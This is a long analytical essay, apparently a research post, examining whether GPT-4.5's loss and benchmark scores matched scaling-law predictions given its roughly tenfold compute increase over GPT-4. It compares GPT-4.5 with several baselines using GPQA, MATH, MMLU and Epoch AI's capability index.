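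Adding no new text therefore does surprisingly little harm in the first tenfold increase in parameters. It does more harm in the second, which lowers the loss by 0.011, compared with 0.019 for a balanced increase. Further increases in parameters would gain very little, because even an infinitely large model would still have the text term of 0.040, about half of the reducible loss at the start.

The original Chinchilla values give more weight to text, but the result is similar, a fall of 25% instead of 30%. GPT-4 reportedly had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. If the active parameters are treated as the whole model, both versions of the formula predict that a tenfold increase in parameters alone would lower the loss by about 0.028.

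OpenAI's staff have described something like this limit. In the company's April 2025 video on GPT-4.5's pretraining, one of the team said that compute had mostly limited their work up to and including GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5, for some aspects of the data, "we are much more data bound". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, also has the team saying, "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce."

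The GPT-4.5 team attributed the problem partly to the method of learning. One member said that transformers use data very productively, but that "there's a ceiling to how deep of an insight" they can gain from it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team estimated that today's models are roughly 100,000 times less efficient than people at learning from data. They hoped for a series of improvements of 10% or 20% each, like those that had made training cheaper.

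The remark about being data bound covered only some of the data, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 had no new text. OpenAI's launch announcement attributes the model to more data and compute, and to changes in architecture and training, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more data it used. If the amount grew at all, the formula predicts a loss between the two cases above, which differ by less than 0.005. A shortage of text is therefore a poor explanation for any large disappointment with GPT-4.5, at least if the formula holds anywhere near this scale. A shortage is more of a concern for the next tenfold increase in compute.

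### What OpenAI has said about GPT-4.5's loss

OpenAI has not published a loss curve or any loss figures for GPT-4.5. The only evidence that its loss was on trend is what the company's staff have said.

On launch day, Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projections. In the April discussion, a team member called predictable loss on unseen text a defining feature of the GPT models, and Deciphr AI also records a remark that scaling laws will "probably keep going for a long time".

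The team prefers to measure loss on OpenAI's private code, which avoids a problem that affects both loss and public tests. If the text used to measure loss resembles the training text, a change that only helps the model memorise will look like a gain in intelligence.

Code is only one kind of text, though, and one of the speakers said that the results of this sort of research depend heavily on the chosen measure. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model's loss fell on the kind of text it was trained on, it also fell on books and encyclopaedia articles, with a roughly constant gap between them. Their models were far smaller, but the finding makes it less likely that GPT-4.5 improved only on code.

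A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI kept changing the run during training. The team fixed bugs, and some of their other changes helped more than they had expected. They were also surprised by how differently parts of their work scaled. If the final loss matched a forecast made before the run, that may be partly due to improvements the forecast left out. The model could then have been on the trend for OpenAI's efforts as a whole but slightly below the trend for compute alone.

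With the refitted formula, the difference between a balanced tenfold increase in compute and one with no new text is about 0.2% of the total loss, which is too small for a statement as loose as "it matched the projection" to reveal. OpenAI could probably measure such a difference, but staff speaking informally would have had little reason to mention it. Their remarks do make a large failure unlikely, because it would have been obvious on the loss curves they spent months watching. However, they had an interest in presenting the model well.

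### From loss to test scores

Even with an exact figure for the loss, we could not predict how many more questions GPT-4.5 would get right. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in those results.

A model's loss falls with every small rise in the probability it gives to the right token, but most tests give credit only for a right answer. The difference matters most when an answer takes many steps. If a mathematics problem has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem 12% of the time. Halving its error rate, so that it gets each step right 95% of the time, raises that to 36%, a gain of 24 points. A better model, with 99.5% accuracy on each step, already solves the problem 90% of the time, and halving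 its error rate raises that to only 95%, a gain of 5 points.

Weights & Biases says that small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in what a model does. In the example, this is true of only the first of the two models. Whether it is true also depends on which tokens improve, which the average loss doesn't show.

A change in loss of 1% or 2% can come with a gain that people would notice, as it did with Chinchilla. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The refitted formula predicts a difference in loss of 0.026 between the two models, and the published formula predicts 0.057. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. For GPT-4.5, the refitted formula predicts a fall in loss of 0.028, and the published one predicts 0.041.

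Stronger models have fewer MMLU questions left to get right, so GPT-4.5 should not be expected to gain another seven points. On a harder test, the same fall in loss could bring more than seven points, or almost none if the questions need a skill that ordinary text rarely demonstrates. Reinforcement learning during post-training can also raise a model's mathematics score a great deal without improving how well the base model predicts text.

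## The argument that tenfold compute buys half a generation

Since a fall in loss cannot tell us how many more questions a model will answer correctly, many people judged GPT-4.5 by comparing it with OpenAI's earlier releases. The model's defenders had an argument, based on the version numbers, that the improvement should have been modest:

1. Each GPT generation, meaning a whole step in the version number, took about 100 times the training compute of the one before.
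2. GPT-4.5 took about 10 times the training compute of GPT-4.
3. Capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.
4. Nothing else that matters changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.
5. So GPT-4.5 should have gained about half as much over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3.

If gains grow with the logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase brings the same gain. A generation's hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so one tenfold increase would bring half a generation's gain.

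Karpathy supplied much of this argument in notes he published on launch day. His rule that half a version number corresponds to tenfold compute matches the convention OpenAI's staff have described, and the review *GPT4.5* also reports it. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes his description of how such a step feels. Karpathy remembered a hackathon two years earlier where people had searched for prompts that GPT-4 handled better than GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but "slam dunk" examples were hard to find. He tested GPT-4.5 for a few days with that memory in mind and had the same impression, that everything was a little better in ways that were hard to point to.

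Willison introduces Karpathy's passage as a comment on how limited GPT-4.5's improvements were for a tenfold increase in compute. Karpathy was more favourable, because he remembered the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as just as hard to see.

When Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen why OpenAI hadn't called the model GPT-5, Chen compared the step to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and said that the new model "aligns with what 4.5 would be". On Chen's account, the name partly reflects how the model performed against OpenAI's projections, so outsiders can't use it to check those projections.

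### How large a generation was

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to tmychow. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 70 times that, somewhat less than the conventional hundredfold increase per generation. On a log scale, a tenfold increase is 0.54 of a 70-fold one (log 10 / log 70).

Training compute probably grew more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, or 117 times as many. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-3 on less text than GPT-2.

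A hundredfold increase is therefore a reasonable approximation for both steps. But some estimates of GPT-4's compute are based on the hundredfold rule, so they aren't evidence for it. For example, one of tmychow's three estimates multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100.

The size of a generation also depends on GPT-4's compute, which is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 between 27-fold and 147-fold. A tenfold step would be 0.70 of a generation at the low end of that interval and 0.46 at the high end. If the step from GPT-3 was 70-fold, then an increase of 6 to 20 times for GPT-4.5 would be 0.42 to 0.71 of a generation. With both uncertainties combined, GPT-4.5's step was roughly 0.4 to 0.8 of a generation, measured by compute.

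### Whether equal multiples bring equal gains

If a generation means a hundredfold increase in compute, a tenfold increase is half a generation whether or not the model improves. The argument applies to capability only if capability rises with the logarithm of compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide some evidence that it does. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. They also gave each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

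score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve uses no information about compute, so the logarithmic relation isn't built into the capability numbers.

The researchers then took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same training recipe at several sizes. They fitted a straight line to each:

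capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b rises as training methods improve. On average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. A 70-fold increase adds 0.71.

This is weak evidence for a straight line, because each family has only four models and the slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20. At those slopes, tenfold compute gains between 0.28 and 0.46 units. Llama 3.1, the family whose largest model comes closest to GPT-4.5 in compute, has the lowest slope. That could mean returns diminish at large scale, but Ho and colleagues trust this slope less than the other two and can't explain why it is so low.

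Even if the line is straight, users may notice some gains less than others of the same size. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of thezvi's review wrote that when two models differ only twofold in compute, it is usually hard to find clear wins for the larger one, and its advantage is a vague impression over many answers. GPT-4.5's advantage seemed similar to him, and he suggested that perhaps "10x is the new 2x". Another commenter expected gains to become harder to see as models improve, because appreciating them takes more care and a better ear for language. If either is right, GPT-4.5's benchmark scores could be on trend even though people notice less improvement than they did with earlier models.

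### The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The biggest problem for the half-generation argument is that GPT-4 was also only half a version number above GPT-3.5, and people thought it was a great advance.

OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training compute, but the naming convention allows a guess. If Chen's comparison means that GPT-3.5 took ten times GPT-3's compute, it took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 took seven times as much. If GPT-3.5 was instead halfway between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 took 8.4 times as much. Neither estimate uses evidence about chips or training time, so the true multiple could be quite different. By these estimates, though, the proportional increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was, if anything, slightly smaller than the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

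According to tmychow, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks and reached human level on some. In the launch demonstration it turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. If equal multiples of compute bring equal gains, GPT-4.5 should have been just as impressive. Lambert, who follows these models closely, admitted he had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious.

Karpathy in effect answers that people remember the earlier step as larger than it was. Dominik Lukes, whose posts thezvi collected, felt vindicated because he had been saying for over a year that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was much smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. His comparison fits the half-generation argument, since the first jump is half a step in the version number and the second is a whole one.

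The commenter who wrote that "10x is the new 2x" remembers GPT-4's release differently. He looked up a thread he had written shortly afterwards, which lists puzzle-like questions that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 got right. GPT-4 also knew more obscure facts and was harder to trick. Such cases were unusual, he says, but people who looked for them easily found them.

His thread is better evidence than Karpathy's recollection because he wrote it at the time. The two accounts are compatible if the models gave similar answers to ordinary prompts and different ones to difficult prompts. We still need to explain why fans of GPT-4 could post questions that only the new model answered correctly, while many fans of GPT-4.5 posted poems and jokes and argued about taste.

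Much of the contrast probably comes from the models people had been using before each release. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT introduced the public to GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released no stronger model in between. tmychow noted that GPT-4.5 followed two years of better models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above the original GPT-4, but in October 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already three quarters of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5.

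Another LessWrong commenter called GPT-4o roughly "GPT-4.25" and thought some recent models might have used four or five times GPT-4's compute. That may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-4o used three times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 used only about 3.3 times GPT-4o's, a step of 0.28 of a generation. One reader on the thread disagreed with this explanation, replying that he would still have noticed a large jump from the original GPT-4, and he hadn't.

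Post-training had also improved the older models. Tal Delbari, quoted by thezvi, called GPT-4.5 undercooked. He thought OpenAI's teams had improved GPT-4 a great deal after its release and hadn't had the same time with the new model. Lambert adds that small models are much quicker to experiment with, which allows better post-training. Reasoning training had an especially large effect. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that it lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. If so, training o1 to reason helped about as much as GPT-4.5's whole increase in compute.

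Saturated tests are another possible explanation, because the same improvement adds fewer points to a score that is already high. GPT-3.5's scores on the popular tests of 2023 were low enough for GPT-4 to make large gains, which left much less room for later models to improve. But by 2025 there were harder tests, such as SimpleQA, on which GPT-4.5 could still have gained many points. Saturation therefore explains small gains on MMLU better than it explains the general disappointment.

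People's preferences between answers allow a rough comparison that avoids saturated tests. GPT-4.5's win rate over GPT-4o was 57% to 63%, while Labenz recalled GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5 by 70% to 30%. In log-odds (the logarithm of wins over losses), GPT-4.5's lead was between a third and two thirds as large as GPT-4's. If GPT-4.5 used 3.3 to 10 times GPT-4o's compute, and preference in log-odds rises with the logarithm of compute, its lead should have been 0.6 to 1.1 times as large as GPT-4's. The two ranges barely overlap, which hints at a shortfall, but the raters and prompts were different, and GPT-4o's compute is a guess.

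### Better methods and effective compute

More than compute changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, contrary to the argument's assumption. In the nearly two years between the releases, developers learned to get more from the same number of operations. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mentions new supervision techniques for GPT-4.5 itself. Researchers allow for such progress by using effective compute, which counts each operation for more as methods improve.

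Estimates of the yearly gain vary. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about three times a year in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), and tmychow assumes four. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that b, the part of capability that compute doesn't explain, rose by 0.297 units a year among leading models. They convert this into compute using the slope k, which is 0.168, and get e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. The Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives a gain of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50 times a year.

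If efficiency triples each year, it grows ninefold in two years, so GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in training compute becomes a 90-fold increase in effective compute. That looks like nearly a whole generation, so one could expect GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.

But the hundredfold convention counts only raw compute, and methods also improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Those releases were 2.8 years apart. If efficiency tripled each year, it rose about 22-fold over that time, so the 70-fold increase in raw compute was a 1,500-fold increase in effective compute. The 90-fold increase in effective compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is then log 90 / log 1,500, or 0.61, of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of efficiency growth, counting two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

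| Efficiency gain per year | GPT-3 to GPT-4, effective compute | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, effective compute | GPT-4.5's step, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70× | 10× | 0.54 |
| 3× | 1,500× | 90× | 0.61 |
| 4× | 3,400× | 160× | 0.62 |
| 6× | 11,000× | 360× | 0.64 |
| 50× | 4,000,000× | 25,000× | 0.67 |

The disagreement about how fast efficiency improves hardly matters here, because a faster rate enlarges both steps. The choice of dates has a similarly small effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, and Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's training ended around September 2024. Counting from the end of training makes the two intervals closer in length and, if efficiency triples each year, raises GPT-4.5's step to almost 0.7 of a generation. Uncertainty about GPT-4.5's raw compute matters more. Using release dates and the same rate of efficiency improvement,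 a sixfold increase in raw compute gives 0.54 of a generation and a twentyfold increase gives 0.71.

When Chen explained the name GPT-4.5 to Kantrowitz, he mentioned "efficiency improvements" as well as compute. But the evidence about OpenAI's chips makes it unlikely that the tenfold figure includes two years of better methods.

Effective compute makes the comparison with GPT-3.5 harder to explain away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out close together, so better methods can't have added much to that step. Even if we allow a full year of progress, which would triple effective compute, the 8.4-fold increase in raw compute becomes only a 25-fold increase in effective compute. GPT-4.5's 90-fold increase is 1.4 times as large on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, GPT-4.5 should have been a clearly bigger improvement on the original GPT-4 than GPT-4 was on GPT-3.5.

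Ho and colleagues' formula predicts that tenfold compute alone would produce a gain of 0.39 units over GPT-4 on their scale. Adding two years of better methods, at 0.297 units a year, raises the prediction to 0.98. The actual gain was 0.49, which is 0.10 above the first prediction and half the second. The second prediction is probably too high, because every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so part of the yearly improvement comes from a technique that OpenAI did not use in GPT-4.5.

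### What the version number can support

A tenfold increase in compute was unlikely to improve GPT-4.5 over GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, so the half-generation argument is a good reply to anyone who expected that. With better methods included, it was reasonable to expect about 0.6 or 0.7 of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, measured from the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

This argument is a poor reply to people who expected another improvement like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because it implies that they were right to expect at least that much. If GPT-4.5 improved on the original GPT-4 by less than that, the argument is wrong somewhere, most likely in assuming that each tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain.

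The name "4.5" doesn't show which of these happened, because OpenAI's convention labels the amount of compute. People easily confuse compute with capability. Deciphr AI's notes describe the project's goal as a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4, but if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, ten times the compute adds a fixed amount of capability rather than multiplying it by ten.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so GPT-4.5 is 47% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its position near the midpoint is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the half-generation argument. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch attributes GPT-5's lead to a large increase in post-training.

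## Predicted and observed scores, measured from GPT-4

Test scores measure improvement more directly than version numbers do. GPT-4.5 scored as well as or better than most methods predict for a model with its training compute. The exception is an Epoch AI method for estimating compute from scores, by which GPT-4.5 performed like a model with about a third of its compute. The results differ mainly because the methods compare GPT-4.5 with different older models.

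### Science and mathematics questions

Epoch AI ran dozens of models on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 and plotted their scores against estimates of their training compute. GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models below that threshold mostly do no better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. On MATH Level 5 the rise is about 17 points, but the scores are much more scattered.

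GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, so a model with ten times its compute should score about 45%. If compute increased 6 to 20 times, the predicted score is 42% to 49%. OpenAI reported 71.4% for GPT-4.5, according to *GPT 4.5 Released*, a summary of the launch by the software company Helicone. The gain of 38 points is more than three times the predicted 12. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists human scores of about 65% for specialists answering questions in their own field and 34% for experts from other fields.

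The gain is too large to be luck. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 95% margin of error on the gain is about 9 points either way. GPT-4.5 probably hadn't memorised the questions in pretraining. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, as October 2023, and Ho and colleagues date the release of GPQA Diamond to 20 November 2023. OpenAI could still have used similar questions in post-training.

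OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 itself, so the two scores come from different testers. To check whether developers exaggerate their GPQA results, Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models with its own measurements. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, and OpenAI's score for GPT-5 was 1.2 points higher than Epoch's. However, Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the check could easily miss a small exaggeration. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's score of 53.6% is almost 5 points above Epoch's 49%, though OpenAI may have tested a later version. Taking 5 points off GPT-4.5's score would still leave it more than 20 points above the prediction.

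A better explanation is that GPT-4 is a poor baseline. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B came out a year after GPT-4 and scored 42% with slightly less compute. DeepSeek-V2 also scored 42%, with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. So developers had found ways to add about 10 points without a larger training run.

The version of GPT-4 may matter too. Epoch AI could not get GPQA or MATH results for OpenAI's March 2023 model, so it used the June 2023 update. It treats gains measured from the update as a loose lower bound on gains from the original, which makes sense only if the update was at least as good. But the June version scores lower than the March one on Epoch's broader index of capabilities, so 33% may be too low a starting point.

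Using a 2024 model as the baseline removes much of the difference in methods. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, came out in July 2024, around the time OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, and scored 51%. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58%. Anthropic hasn't published that model's compute, but Epoch AI quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying it cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4.

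The table applies the rate of 12 points per tenfold increase to all three baselines. It assumes 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, and the ranges reflect the uncertainty about that figure.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Baseline compute (FLOP) | Prediction for GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's 71.4% minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45% (42–49%) | 26 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 51% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 60% (57–64%) | 11 points |
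| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 58% | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70% (67–74%) | 1 point |

Most of the 26-point surplus over GPT-4 therefore comes from methods that improved while compute also increased. GPT-4.5 is almost exactly on trend when measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An S-shaped curve probably fits better than a straight line, however, because scores on a test like this range from 25% to 100% and rise fastest in the middle. Most of the larger models behind Epoch's 12 points scored around 40%, on the lower part of the curve. An S-shaped curve as steep as the straight line at 40% predicts 43% for GPT-4.5 from the GPT-4 baseline, 65% from Llama 3.1 405B and 76% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 would then be 7 points above the trend from Llama and 5 points below the trend from Claude. Sampling error alone could account for either gap, so GPT-4.5's score on GPQA Diamond is neither clearly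 above nor clearly below the trend from the 2024 models.

MATH Level 5 is less useful for testing the prediction. GPT-4's score of 21% predicts 38% for GPT-4.5, and Llama 3.1 405B's score of 45% predicts 58%, but OpenAI's launch results used the AIME for mathematics instead. A MATH score would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers had evidently found ways to teach competition mathematics that don't need a larger model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had already reached 58% in September 2024 with 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of GPT-4.5's compute, and GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, scored the same 48% as GPT-4o.

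### Extending the Llama 3 trend

Using models from a single family is one way to hold methods roughly constant. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In an essay, tmychow assumes that Meta's methods improved little in that time, so that the models differ mainly in compute. tmychow fits a curve to their benchmark scores and extends it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds that it is "on track with, if not beating" the trend.

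The curve estimates what Meta would have achieved by training a Llama 3 model with GPT-4.5's compute, so it doesn't use GPT-4's scores. tmychow also tried starting from GPT-4 and assuming a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, or 16-fold over two years. The resulting predictions were very similar to the curve's.

The two approaches agree only if GPT-4 scored like a Llama 3 model trained with a sixteenth of GPT-4's compute, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's GPQA results fit this well. GPT-4 scored 33%, between Llama 3 8B (30%, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP) and Llama 3 70B (38%, trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Interpolating between the two Llama models gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a score of 33%.

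The same results allow a rough version of the Llama 3 fit for GPQA Diamond. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 scored 25%, 45% and 51%. If the 8B model used as much compute as its Llama 3 predecessor, a line from the 8B to the 405B model rises 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A line from the 70B to the 405B model rises only 9 points. Extending these lines to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives 62% and 58%, well below the 71.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5.

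The assumption that Meta's methods barely changed is doubtful. Between April and July 2024, its 70B model improved from 38% to 45% on GPQA Diamond and from 22% to 39% on MATH Level 5, although Epoch lists both versions with the same training compute. A curve through models from both dates mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better training, which could make it too steep or too flat. Predicting GPT-4.5's scores also requires a long extrapolation from few models, because it used five or six times as much compute as the largest of them.

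A reader commenting on tmychow's essay argues that pretraining is very hard to compare without access to the base models, because post-training has become more effective over time and perhaps more focused on the tests people care about. OpenAI may have post-trained GPT-4.5 better than Meta post-trained Llama 3, in which case GPT-4.5 could score above Meta's curve even if its pretraining had gone slightly worse than the curve predicts.

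### Working backwards from scores to compute

Epoch AI's older figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a poor estimate of what OpenAI used, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute predicted. The figure is roughly the compute an efficient 2024 model would have needed to get the same test scores, and it is only 30% of the best estimate of what OpenAI used.

Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown compute from its scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. The estimate is the median across the tests. Because methods improve over time, Epoch leaves out reference models that did worse for their compute than the Llama 3 family. The curves are therefore fitted only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3, some of them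 much more efficient.

The survey lists GPT-4.5's figure with those of a group of models, beginning with Gemini 1.5 Pro, under the note "Compute imputed from benchmark scores", and doesn't explain it separately. Epoch AI chose not to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was too recent, and the model's better methods would have made its compute look larger than it was. GPT-4.5 came out three weeks after Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the same objection should apply to its figure. If it does, an equally up-to-date model would have needed less than 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match GPT-4.5, and the shortfall is larger than it looks.

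The method is also imprecise. Epoch AI tested it by leaving out models with known compute and imputing their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The best estimate of GPT-4.5's true compute is 3.3 times the imputed figure, within that range. If GPT-4.5 used 6 times GPT-4's compute, the discrepancy falls to a factor of 2, an ordinary error for this method. If it used 20 times, the discrepancy is a factor of 6.6, which would be hard to explain by the method's error alone.

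None of the models in the accuracy test used more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the method's accuracy for a model as large as GPT-4.5 is unknown. When Epoch left out Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of them, the method gave an estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute, about a third too low. When Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate for the same model was 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth too high. Small differences in score also produce large differences in estimated compute. On a test where tenfold compute adds 12 points, a model that scores 6 points below the trend appears to have used only about 30% of its actual compute. Near the top of the curve, where extra compute adds less, an even smaller gap has the same effect.

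By tmychow's Llama 3 fit, GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as a Llama 3 model trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's imputed figure implies that it scored about as well as a more efficient model trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both can be right if Epoch's reference models needed only about a quarter of the compute that Llama 3 needed for the same scores. One of those reference models, Qwen2.5-72B, scored almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch's index of capabilities with about a fifth of the compute.

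GPT-4.5 thus did well for its compute by Meta's standards and rather badly by the standards of the most efficient models. This is evidence about how efficient OpenAI's methods were, but it doesn't show that extra compute brought smaller gains than usual. If a company's methods are a third as efficient as the best, its models will score below the best models' trend at every size, even if each tenfold increase in compute raises their scores by the usual amount. Separating the two explanations would require scores for smaller models that OpenAI trained by the same methods as GPT-4.5. OpenAI presumably has some, because Mark Chen said it had projected GPT-4.5's performance from earlier models.

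### Many benchmarks at once

A single test can make a model look better or worse than it is, so an average over many tests is a useful check. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a rescaled, regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the data of 1 September 2026, the original GPT-4 scored 126.2, GPT-4o 128.8 and GPT-4.5 137.6.

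GPT-4.5 gained 11.4 points over GPT-4. The 90% intervals are 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain is probably between 7 and 17 points.

The index gives nearly the same result as the original scale, on which GPT-4.5 gained slightly more than tenfold compute alone would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so the Llama slopes that Ho and colleagues measured imply a gain of about 9 index points, with a range of 7 to 11. GPT-4.5 gained 2 points more than that. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, and, as on the original scale, allowing for two years of better methods would turn it into a shortfall.

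The index also lets us compare GPT-4.5's gain with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was a problem for the half-generation argument. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released the same day scores 9.0 points higher, and the original GPT-4 scores 13.2 points higher. GPT-4.5's gain over the original GPT-4, 11.4 points, is between the two. By this measure, GPT-4.5 disappointed people even though its step was about as large as the one that amazed them in GPT-4. Similar steps are what we should expect from similar multiples of compute. Better methods should have made GPT-4.5's step about 1.4 times as large, so there may still have been a modest shortfall, but the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 105 to 118, is too wide to tell.

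Epoch AI also fits a line to the scores of the best non-reasoning models by release date. When GPT-4.5 came out, the line was at 135.6, which is 2.1 points below GPT-4.5's score. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the line at its own release, a similar margin. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 improved as much as predicted, because the line tracks release dates instead of compute, and GPT-4.5, as its last point, pulls it upwards.

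GPT-4.5 also had close rivals by then. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, had scored 135.8 three weeks earlier, and the corresponding line for reasoning models was already at 143.8.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, but a model needs scores on only four of them to be included in the index, so two models' scores may depend on quite different tests. Most of the tests involve reasoning, coding or using a computer, and only a handful mainly measure knowledge. If pretraining improves knowledge most, the index probably understates GPT-4.5's gains.

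It is hard to say what 11 points mean in practice. Ho and colleagues convert scores into the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Under their formula, GPT-4.5 could handle tasks about six times as long as GPT-4 could, while a tenfold increase in compute alone would predict about four times. The formula fits measured task lengths fairly well, but they call this interpretation of the scores fairly speculative.

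### MMLU and SWE-bench

GPT-4.5's improvement looks much weaker on MMLU. The usually cited scores are 70.0% for GPT-3.5, 86.4% for GPT-4 and about 89.6% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4 gained 16 points over GPT-3.5, while GPT-4.5 gained only about 3 over GPT-4, although the increases in compute were probably similar.

Log-odds make the comparison fairer because they give more weight to gains near 100%. By that measure, GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 (0.30) is still less than a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 (1.00).

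Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, however, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Epoch AI describes the test as saturated and cites a score of 93% for o3, a much stronger model, so the ceiling may not be far above 93%. The table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings, measuring a model's room for improvement as the gap between its score and the ceiling.

| Highest attainable score | Gain, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Gain, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Second gain as share of first |
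|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 94% | 1.36 | 0.58 | 43% |
| 93% | 1.46 | 0.70 | 48% |

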